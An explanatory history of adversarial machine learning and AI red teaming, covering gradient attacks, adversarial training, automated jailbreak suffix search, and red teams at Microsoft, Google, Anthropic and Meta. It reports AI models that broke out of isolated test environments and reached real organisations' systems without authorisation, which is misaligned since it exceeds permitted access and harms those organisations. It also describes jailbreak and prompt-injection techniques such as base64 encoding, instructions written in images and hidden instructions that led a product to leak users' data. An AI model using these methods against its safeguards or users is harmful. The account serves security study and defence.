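The deep learning group, led by Christian Szegedy, came across the problem while studying what networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, the group looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label and expected a different background or a differently shaped object. The changes it found were almost invisible. Goodfellow, a co-author of the group's paper, has acknowledged that the Cagliari paper came out earlier in 2013, but he also has a 2012 email that mentions Szegedy's work, and he describes the two discoveries as concurrent.

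Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. Many people had suspected that the cause was extreme nonlinearity. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes an input *x* by η, the total changes by *w*·η, where *w* is the list of weights. Suppose the attacker may change each of *n* pixels by at most ε, and the average size of a weight is *m*. By moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the attacker raises the total by ε*mn*. For a picture with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the total rises by 7.84. Each pixel contributes only 0.01 on average, but the contributions all have the same sign, whereas those from random noise would mostly cancel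 out.

If networks behave roughly like this, an attacker can treat the network as linear near a given picture and calculate the change in one go:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here *J* is the error score that training reduces, θ represents the network's parameters and *y* is the correct label. The gradient shows how the error changes with each pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that change. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient calculation per image, whereas Szegedy's attack needed a slow search for each one. With ε at 0.25, on digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A stronger network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

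The success of such a crude attack is good evidence for the linear explanation, though it doesn't rule out other causes. The Cagliari results fit this explanation only partly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that some strongly nonlinear models resisted attack better, and the nonlinear PDF detector did withstand more changes than the linear one, but attackers could still evade it with enough changes.

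A cheap attack also made a defence affordable. In adversarial training, the designer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the error on ordinary and altered pictures:

$$\tfrac12 J(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 J\big(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)$$

The network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. The paper gives at least as much attention to ordinary accuracy, the usual concern of machine learning researchers, and reports that adversarial training cut the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow later noted that the trained network resisted the attack used in training but not attacks that used more computation.

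Researchers could now report good results because they had attacked their own model badly. Goodfellow and Papernot addressed this with CleverHans, an attack library they built with many other contributors. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018), which used the library, repeats the reasoning behind it. If researchers each write their own version of an attack, a reader can't tell whether a high score comes from a robust model or a weak attack. CleverHans provided reference versions, so that a researcher could run the fast gradient sign method with one function call. The library was also useful to attackers, since the camera paper aimed to fool software that identifies which type of camera took a photograph.

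Goodfellow told the audience at his 2018 keynote that benchmarking with CleverHans would let them be sure their model was robust to the best known attacks. This is true only of the attacks in the library, as implemented there. A defence can still fail against an attack designed to break it, as defensive distillation had.

### Madry and colleagues: the attacker inside the training objective

In 2017, Aleksander Madry and four colleagues turned adversarial training into a single mathematical problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

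$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the change δ, of at most ε per pixel, that makes the error *L* as large as possible. In the outer part, the designer adjusts the parameters θ to make that worst-case error small on average. Ordinary training leaves out the inner part. The formula includes the threat model, so assuming a different attacker means changing the set of allowed δ.

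Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Madry's group approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack repeats a small version of the fast gradient sign step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π returns any pixel that has moved past the limit to the limit. If ε is 0.3 and a pixel that started at 0.5 has reached 0.85, Π returns it to 0.8. Taking many small steps lets the attacker adjust when the slope changes along the way, which the one-step method can't do. Biggio and Roli pointed out that the Cagliari attack had already followed the slope and projected back into the allowed region, and they called the later version an independent rediscovery.

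Dalvi and colleagues had already proposed training against a simulated opponent in 2004, by repeatedly retraining a spam filter on simulated attacks. For some linear classifiers, the inner problem has an exact solution. The attacker's best change reduces the classifier's margin by an amount that depends only on ε and the size of the weights, so training against the attacker is the same as adding a penalty for large weights. For these simple models, this gives a firmer basis to the regularisation that the Berkeley group suggested in 2006 as a speculative defence.

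Carlini came to prefer projected gradient descent to his own attack because it was simpler. He had called one variant of his attack "projected gradient descent" in the 2016 paper. He didn't think a method consisting of gradient descent deserved a new name. He now thinks the name helped the later attack spread, although he says it deserved to win on technical grounds.

The simpler attack, projected gradient descent, was also fast enough for adversarial training, which requires attacking every training image repeatedly. Carlini and Wagner's attack could take 200,000 steps per image (20 rounds of 10,000), so one pass over the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits would take up to 12 billion steps. A ten-step version of projected gradient descent needs 600,000.

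The resulting defence for handwritten digits was unusually durable. A year later, Gilmer and colleagues reported that, despite many attempts, nobody had broken it under its own rules, which allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.3. Other researchers had already defeated it outside those rules by measuring the size of the change differently.

### The 2018 dispute over realistic attackers

Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would solve the toy game of norm-constrained attacks and then protect models in situations that are harder to score. In his keynote to a workshop at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, he called the outcome disappointing. The best defences were trained directly on the score, and they protected models only up to the norm limit used in training.

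He recommended that researchers first define the game by stating what each side can do, what each side loses by failing, what the attacker knows and who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. He wanted research on attackers without norm constraints, on tasks other than vision and on messy real problems. He also argued that security needs its own goals. If two models make the same number of mistakes, a defender should prefer the one whose mistakes are harder to find, less useful to an attacker or less likely to transfer to other models.

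Goodfellow also suggested asking how often a model will be attacked. Defences usually make a model worse on ordinary inputs, so whether one is worth using depends on the mixture of inputs the model will receive. He calculated that one defence for ImageNet photographs would be worthwhile only if at least 7.1% of the inputs were adversarial. He warned that the true figure was uncertain, since a better attack could reduce the defence's accuracy.

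The following month, Gilmer and four co-authors, all of them at Google Brain except Ryan Adams, examined more than fifty papers proposing defences. They found that nearly all used the same rules, under which the attacker gets a random picture from the test data and may change it only within a norm constraint. The group extended the Berkeley taxonomy with a more detailed account of what an attacker may submit, and looked for a realistic example of each case.

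| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks or sounds ordinary to people nearby | A voicemail that gives commands to a home voice assistant |
| Any input that carries a particular message or function | Spam and malware |
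| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They separated this from the attacker's goal, which may be one particular error or any error, and from how much the attacker knows. The pirate's change in the second row doesn't need to be subtle, because people watching the boxing match without paying will put up with an odd border round it. The researchers could not find a real product for which the rule in the first row made sense, even though it was the closest match to the rules in most defence papers.

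Gilmer and colleagues went through the examples that those papers gave. The most common was the altered stop sign, and they observed that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, since some blow down. Gilmer and colleagues also described what they called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unmodified inputs.

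They then tested the handwritten-digit defence from Madry's group against an attacker who could make any change that left the digit readable. Changing only the background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle required no knowledge of the model, and half the time it caused an error within six attempts. The result is a little unfair to Madry's group, who had never claimed protection against such changes, but it shows that a defence's score under one set of rules is a poor guide to its score under another.

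Carlini has since given the best reason for working under a norm constraint, which is that it makes the attacker's job harder, so anyone who can fool a model with tiny changes can also fool it with large ones. This is a good argument for attack papers but not for defence papers, because a model that resists tiny changes may still fail against large ones.

Goodfellow recorded one disagreement with his co-authors in the paper. They held that a model with more errors should generally be easier to attack, so a defence that increases ordinary errors should count as less secure until someone proves otherwise. He replied that the number of errors matters less than how easy they are to find and reuse. The fast gradient sign method reaches only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but nearly all of those fool an undefended model. Which view is right depends on the attacker. A high error rate mainly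 helps unskilled attackers who try inputs at random, because those who can calculate a gradient barely need it.

By 2018, machine learning researchers had adopted much from security. They could publish attacks as results in their own field, and that year ICML accepted a paper in which Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke other researchers' defences. White-box and black-box were standard terms, and defence papers stated a limit on the attacker, though often without explaining why a real attacker would respect it.

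Machine learning researchers took longer to start looking at the whole system. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work under the standard rules that tried to secure a real product and analysed the threats to it. They mentioned protections outside the classifier, such as a voice assistant that tells its owner whenever it receives a command, or a phone that checks the depth and heat of a face as well as its picture. The Cagliari researchers already thought more in this way, perhaps because spam filters and malware detectors already have opponents. Biggio and Roli list defences such as decoy services that collect new attacks, frequent retraining and checks by human experts, as well as changes to the learning algorithm.

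### Kolter, Zou and Fredrikson

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) described an influential attack and drew on both fields. J. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked on defences with mathematical guarantees. His colleague Matt Fredrikson had co-written a 2015 security conference paper on extracting private information from a model through its answers. They wrote the 2023 paper with Andy Zou, a doctoral student, and co-authors who included Carlini.

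Earlier jailbreaks mostly depended on a person writing a clever prompt. Zou and colleagues automated this with a program that searches for text which, added to a request, makes the model less likely to refuse. The search uses gradients, but a program can't change a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel. Biggio and colleagues had faced a similar problem with keyword counts, and had suggested choosing the permitted change that best matches the direction of the gradient. Zou and colleagues used the gradient in a similar way to find candidate changes, then tested them. They ran the search on models whose parameters anyone can download, and some of the resulting text also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters they couldn't see. Papernot's black-box attack had relied on the same tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models.

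The attack did not need invisible changes, and the added text was often gibberish that any reader would notice. In the 2018 taxonomy's terms, the attacker could submit anything that still carried the request. A separate filter may also easily catch odd-looking text before it reaches the model, a protection that tests of the model alone would not measure. Kolter, Zou and Fredrikson later founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks on them.

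## Security and red-team groups inside AI companies

Gray Swan tests models that other companies build. The largest AI companies also employ their own testers, and have hired them from computer security, machine learning and, more recently, fields such as psychology and linguistics.

### Three jobs

People who work on security at an AI company usually do one of three jobs. Some protect the company itself, including its computers, customer data and model parameters. A chief information security officer normally runs this work. Meta appointed Assaf Keren to the post in July 2026, after a year of security incidents, according to The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026). He had already founded two cybersecurity companies. Other staff attack the company's models and products to find jailbreaks and prompt injections before criminals do. A third group tests whether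 a model could harm people outside the company, for example by breaking into a network or helping someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose a new model may be able to write a program that breaks into a bank's computers. The security team protects the model from theft. The red team tries to trick it into writing the program for a customer who shouldn't have it. Staff who measure the model's abilities run the program against a test network to see whether it works. Even a jailbreak that rarely succeeds is serious if the program works, but a jailbreak matters much less if it doesn't.

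Companies use the name "red team" for two different jobs. Microsoft's AI Red Team mainly attacks the company's own products, while Anthropic's Frontier Red Team mainly measures what Anthropic's models can do. Microsoft's use is closer to the original meaning in computer security, where a red team attacks its own organisation with permission.

Anthropic also has a Threat Intelligence team, which looks for customers who misuse its models. Unlike a red team, it deals with real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance.

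Measuring a model's hacking ability, the third job, can cause the kind of break-in that the first job is meant to prevent, because the model may reach real systems during a test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, reported three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

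### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft has described its AI red team in more detail than the other companies have described theirs. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that he founded it in 2018. A post on Microsoft's security blog gives the same year, as does *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which adds that the team grew out of earlier red-team work at the company. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) puts the launch in 2019. The founder's date is probably right, and the 2019 date may come from a remark in his CSO interview about how he would have described his job that year.

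At first, the team looked for the flaws that security testers look for in any software, and it also tried to get inputs past classifiers. Siva Kumar told CSO that he would have described his job then as imitating government hackers. Few people did this work, and he repeated a joke that they would all have fit on a 14-foot catamaran.

Much of the team's early output was tools for other security staff. In 2020 Microsoft worked with the non-profit MITRE and other partners on the Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Matrix. The matrix listed methods for attacking machine learning systems, and was similar to ATT&CK, MITRE's existing catalogue of the methods that intruders use against computer networks. Microsoft also released Counterfit, a program that automates attacks on models. Counterfit was for security staff checking a system, whereas the CleverHans library was mainly for researchers.

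#### Starting again after GPT-4

Siva Kumar's team got access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 before the company released ChatGPT in 2022. He wrote that the team's tools, procedures and list of possible failures all stopped working. Part of the reason is that a language model can write anything, so somebody has to decide whether its answer is harmful. With an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, a program can check whether an attack has changed the label.

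Language models also don't give the same answer every time. An ordinary software flaw generally works the same way on each attempt. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, told CSO that an attack on an AI system might work one time in 100, or 10, or 90. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once therefore needs

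$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. That is 5 attempts for an attack that works half the time, 29 for one that works a tenth of the time and 299 for one that works once in 100. A tester who tries such an attack once will miss it 99 times in 100, while a criminal who can resend the prompt automatically will get through eventually. The Berkeley textbook's patient attacker, who makes a million attempts if he has to, is a realistic opponent here.

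Microsoft responded by testing in several rounds and automating the repetitive work. The team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that rewrites and encodes prompts, sends them in bulk and uses other language models to score the replies. In some of its methods, one model searches for prompts that break another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automatic scoring good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but unreliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they needed specialists.

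Siva Kumar's team now also imitates what he calls "a teenager with a potty mouth", because many important jailbreaks came from curious people with time to spare and no technical training. The team has also tested for harm that involves no attacker, by posing as users who have lost a relative or are thinking of harming themselves to see how a chatbot replies. A security engineer may not know whether a reply would make a grieving person feel worse.

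For this reason the team hired people from outside security and machine learning. CSO reported that by June 2026 it included a psychologist, a linguist and a specialist in biological weapons. Siva Kumar also mentioned experts in neuroscience and social psychology, military veterans, people who had been in prison and people who never finished college. He wrote that between them they speak 17 languages. This matters because developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals of harmful requests carried over well to the other three languages, although the models' refusal training had been only in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't assume that this would hold for languages with less text to train on.

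Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each test with five elements: the system, the person using it, the steps taken, the weakness that makes the failure possible and the resulting harm. This resembles a threat model, except that the person may mean no harm. In one test, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender, and counted how often each was shown as a man or a woman over 50 attempts. A security tester who considers only hostile users would have no reason to run this test. But including such harms makes results harder to compare, since two testers are more likely to agree on whether data leaked than on whether a set of pictures is unfair. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that these harms are more subjective than security flaws and harder to measure.

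#### Lessons from 100 products

By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a product could cause and working backwards to the attacks that might lead to it. The same model is more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write stories. Testers should also consider what the model can do. An attacker can hide a request by writing it in base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits. A large model may decode the request and follow it, but a small one may not understand it, in which case the test wastes time. The team also found that larger Phi-3 models were better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but can also make them easier to jailbreak.

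Simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. One model the team tested, which accepts both pictures and text, usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal but often complied when the team wrote the instructions across a picture. Gradient-based attacks take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most companies don't give. Siva Kumar added that his team searched jailbreak forums on 4chan, Reddit, Discord and X and found none of the gibberish that programs such as Zou's generate, but saw "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak that people wrote by hand, all over them.

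The forums are good evidence about amateurs, who swap prompts in public, but much weaker evidence about governments and criminal groups, which have no reason to post what they use. Microsoft's testers also had a different purpose from Carlini and Wagner. Researchers need the strongest attack they can build to test whether a defence has removed a model's errors, but if they want to predict what will soon go wrong for customers, they should probably begin with the prompts that people are already sharing.

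Some of the worst failures came from combining the model with the rest of the product. In one operation, the team discovered the names of a product's internal functions by giving the model instructions in a language that is rare in training data. They then hid further instructions in material that the model read, which made it write a script calling those functions. When the script ran, it sent out users' private data. Sherrets compared the model to a car's engine and advised companies to test the whole product.

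Another flaw was in conventional software. A product processed video with an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the service send requests to internal computers that outsiders can't reach. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. A tester who examined only the model or knew only machine learning would have missed the flaw.

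Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that the work of securing AI systems will never be finished, since people make mistakes and an attacker with enough money can beat almost any system. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, partly by repeating cycles of attack and repair, as they did with Phi-3. They hope prompt injection will be largely brought under control, as the buffer overflow was. That notorious flaw of the early 2000s lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Their hope may be optimistic, because programmers can prevent a buffer overflow by checking the length of the data, but nobody has a comparable check that reliably separates instructions from the text a model is reading. They also advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output.

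Microsoft's red team drew these conclusions about its own company's products. The team describes five cases in detail but doesn't say how often its attacks succeeded overall, so readers can learn methods from the paper but can't judge how secure the products are. The red team is responsible only for finding problems, and the product teams have to fix them.

Microsoft keeps a separate red team for ordinary computer security. Pete Bryan, technical lead of the AI red team, told CSO that the two teams work together more and more because of agents, AI systems that take actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. Agents can have the flaws of ordinary software as well as those of a language model. Bryan thinks "AI red teaming" may eventually stop being a separate name. Microsoft also works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts through the External Red Team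 Alliance, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced in July 2026. The regional experts could help with languages and cultures that Microsoft's own staff don't know.

### Google and Carlini's departure

Staff at Google Brain attacked models mainly to learn about them and publish the results. Carlini joined in 2018, straight after his doctorate. In *Career Update* (2025), he called it a dream job and the best place to do research openly on the problems he thought mattered most.

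Google later merged Brain into DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, and in March 2025 Carlini announced that he was leaving after seven years. He wrote that getting approval to publish had become considerably harder. He thought DeepMind's leaders did not share two of his beliefs. The first is that researchers should publish what they learn about security flaws in machine learning unless there is a good reason not to, because nobody yet knows how to secure these systems and researchers need one another's results. The second is that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without advertising or legal caution.

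Carlini's complaint that Google held up papers is credible but hard to check. He had given colleagues more detail than he made public. He blamed only the leadership and praised his day-to-day managers. Google doesn't seem to have replied publicly, so outsiders can't tell how many papers it held up or why. A company could have good reasons for caution, since a paper about a flaw in its model may help attackers as well as defenders. Carlini kept publishing throughout, but he said he managed it only by forcing papers through whatever the rules were. A junior researcher with the same difficulties might have given up, and outsiders wouldn't know about the unpublished papers.

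Several funders were interested in a security nonprofit he might start, and he briefly considered applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he could leave a company after two months without wasting donors' money. He committed to only one year.

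To explain why another AI company might treat him better, he argued that a company's behavior depends on what its people want and what its procedures make easy or hard. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to staff, from the founders to junior researchers, and thought they shared his view that safety research should be public. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances, so his experience is a poor guide to what an ordinary applicant should expect. But it shows that publication rules can lead a well-known researcher to change employers.

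Carlini stayed beyond the year and was still with the company in June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison, in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”*, linked to work Carlini did at Anthropic in February and to an interview with him there in April.

Besides doing research on attacks, Google employs consultants who attack AI products for paying customers. Daniels and Muneer (2026) wrote *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* as members of Mandiant, the security consultancy within Google Cloud, where Daniels runs part of the "offensive security" business. CSO lists Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among the companies with dedicated AI red teams, but does not give the teams' founding dates, sizes or staff backgrounds.

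### Anthropic's two groups

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team measures what models can do, and a separate group, the Safeguards Research Team, works on stopping people from misusing them.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, came from machine learning. According to the CV he submitted for a US House hearing in December 2025, he earned a doctorate at Oxford on causality and on making models' decisions understandable, then advised the British prime minister on AI and technology from 2020 to 2022. He dates his leadership of the red team from November 2022 and lists no earlier post at Anthropic, so the team may have taken shape some time after he arrived. By the hearing, he had built it up to 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors.

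Keane Lucas came to the same team from security. His entry in InfoconDB, a database of security conference talks, describes him as a former cyberspace operations officer in the US Air Force. His doctorate at Carnegie Mellon was on using machine learning to detect malware, so he had worked in both fields before he joined. Graham's years in government may explain why the team writes for officials as well as researchers. Anthropic's page *Frontier Red Team* states that the researchers turn technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

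In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in hacking competitions designed mostly for people, where it often finished in the top 25% but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. The team also reported that language models without special training in hacking could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers when given suitable tools. Measuring a model by itself can therefore mislead, since better tools can make the same model more dangerous. In other projects that year, the staff let Claude run a small shop in their office for about a month and tested how much it helped people program a robot dog.

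A later study examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to the methods in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 67.3% of the account holders had used AI to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malicious software. Only 6.5% had used it for "lateral movement", which means working deeper into a network after breaking in. The study's scoring system rated 33% of the account holders as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six.

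The rise may partly reflect which accounts Anthropic caught, since the 832 include only those that were caught and had enough detail to study. The researchers also had doubts about the catalogue itself. Security staff have often judged intruders' skill by how many methods they use. In this group, the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, probably because the AI supplied methods that its users didn't understand. The stage at which someone used AI was a better sign of danger. The researchers needed to know the security literature to notice that machine learning had made counting methods a less reliable test of skill.

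Anthropic announced the newer Safeguards Research Team in 2025, after publishing Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters designed to block jailbreaks. Mrinank Sharma led the team at the start, and the announcement named nine other members. The team was to work on jailbreak resistance, automated red teaming, and monitoring for misuse by customers and bad behaviour by the models. It works closely with the larger Safeguards organisation, which runs the protections in Anthropic's products and writes the company's rules for users. The team's researchers can therefore find out quickly whether a defence that did well in a paper also works for customers. Dave Orr, who heads Safeguards, was previously a director of engineering at Google DeepMind, according to Willison.

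Both kinds of work came together in June 2026, when the US government reacted to a jailbreak of Anthropic's newest models and the company took them offline. Willison noted an Axios report that Graham, Orr and Carlini were to meet officials at the Commerce Department. Anthropic described the flaw as potentially a narrow jailbreak and said that nobody had found a universal one, which would work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The distinction matters to engineers because they can often patch a narrow jailbreak, but it may matter less to officials because even one could be enough to get a model to help with something dangerous.

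### Meta's four months with Virtue AI

Meta sought attack expertise by hiring an existing team. On 25 June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of Virtue AI, were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, along with other members of their team. Their start-up sold automated red teaming and filters for deployed AI products. An internal memo listed the safety of AI agents as one of the reasons for the hires. Meta had hired the founders and staff of another start-up, Dreamer, in the same way in March.

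Meta split up the founders rather than putting them in a single red team. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Koyejo to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. Song became vice president of AI research. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) covered her appointment and focused on agents that do economically valuable work. Song had spent her career in security, including years of research on attacks, but her new title was much broader and gives little idea of how much time she was to spend on security.

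Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, reported on 2 October that Meta was letting go of the people it had hired from the start-up. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* names all three founders among those leaving.

The company's explanation, clashing work styles, is vague. It could mean a disagreement about publishing, as in Carlini's case, or about how fast to release products, or something more personal. Meta said that its AI division was still working on safety. Career records go out of date quickly, and anyone relying on the news from June would still think Song was at Meta. Song's departure also came shortly after Meta replaced its chief information security officer, so the people in charge of the company's own security and those working on its models'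 safety changed within the same few months.

### Back to ordinary software

Carlini and Song both worked on flaws in ordinary software before they turned to machine learning. In 2026, language models became good at finding such flaws. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, predicted in an essay that people would soon do much of the important work of finding software flaws by pointing an AI agent at a program's source code and asking it to look for them. According to Willison, a podcast on which Ptacek and two others interviewed Carlini partly inspired the essay.

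Anthropic's output has moved in this direction. By 2026 the Frontier Red Team's page offered a dashboard that tracks flaws the team has reported, a scanner for open-source software, and research on mathematically proving programs correct. In July Anthropic also published two cryptography results that Claude Mythos, its most capable family of models for hacking, had produced. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explains that one is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of AES, a standard cipher, that uses fewer rounds of scrambling than the full version.

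CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported on 6 October that organisations with access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic expects the real total to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. But these are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and they don't show how many of the flaws an attacker would have found or used.

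Mythos' abilities also make its safeguards more important, because a jailbreak could give a criminal the abilities of a skilled hacker, while a jailbreak of a weak model may produce insults or instructions that anyone can find in a library. Anthropic therefore gives vetted security workers access with fewer restrictions, in three tiers. The first is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, the second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and the third, which is the least restricted, is for a small number of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government vet members of the third tier together. The staff who measure the model's abilities and those who try to get past its safeguards both contribute to decisions about who gets this access.

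This is better evidence of a change in companies' priorities than of people moving between fields. Partner organisations found all of the 129,000 flaws, and their security staff had presumably never left ordinary software. Carlini is the clearest possible example of someone returning, but he had never lost interest in programming, and in February 2026 he was using a team of Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. If agents can find most flaws on request, as Ptacek predicts, anyone who returns to security may find that companies need fewer specialists to look for flaws and more people to check the agents' reports and repair the software.

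## What surveys show about the people who test AI systems

Several groups of researchers have questioned people across many organisations about what they know and how they work, which gives a broader view than companies' accounts of the red teams they choose to describe. The early studies mostly covered people who built machine learning systems or protected company networks. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many more people took up red teaming, and researchers began to interview them.

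### What practitioners knew in the early studies

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews conducted for Microsoft with staff at 28 organisations. At each one, the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. Only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing emails and malicious software, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

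Many of the security analysts also wrongly believed that widely used machine learning toolkits such as TensorFlow had already been tested against attacks on models. Their security experience misled them here, because they were used to large companies testing the ordinary software they publish.

The sample was small and included no start-ups. The published figures for how many organisations lacked the right tools are inconsistent, with 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another, but both are close to 90%. Of the 28 organisations, 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so organisations in other fields probably knew even less.

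Bieringer and colleagues studied start-ups, partly because the two multinational companies they first approached turned them down after internal risk assessments. The researchers found 15 participants through public databases and their own contacts. Each participant described a machine learning project, drew how its parts fitted together and marked where someone might attack it. The researchers date the interviews to 2019 but say that COVID-19 forced them to work remotely, so the year is probably a mistake.

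Participants often mixed up attacks on a model with attacks on the computers around it. One started by discussing how someone might get an input past the model and ended up discussing the keys an intruder would need. Another said an attacker would have to break into Google's cloud to corrupt the training data, although uploading bad examples as an ordinary user might be enough. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned a conventional defence such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned a measure that would make an attack on the model harder, such as retraining it, but they had often adopted the measure for another reason, like improving the model's accuracy.

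This was partly ignorance, but it also reflected how the participants worked. Academic researchers usually attacked one model by itself, whereas many participants described a series of steps, sometimes with several models, inside a larger product. A company that loses a valuable model suffers much the same loss whether the thief breaks into a server or copies the model by querying it.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 139 practitioners which of three subjects they knew about, and reported the survey in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*.

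| Knowledge that participants reported | Share of the 139 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 82% | 114 |
| Security | 34.5% | 48 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 28.7% | 40 |
| Machine learning and security | 30.2% | 42 |
| Adversarial machine learning and machine learning | 28% | 39 |
| Adversarial machine learning and security | 18% | 25 |
| All three | 17.3% | 24 |

In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 40 people knew about attacks on machine learning. Nearly all of them also knew machine learning in general, but only about 25 knew security. These figures may overstate how many people come to the subject from machine learning, because the researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and online groups for machine learning practitioners, and so would have missed security staff who never joined such groups. One of the groups was for users of a toolkit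 for attacking and defending models, which probably raised the share who knew about attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to their work.

### Red teamers since ChatGPT

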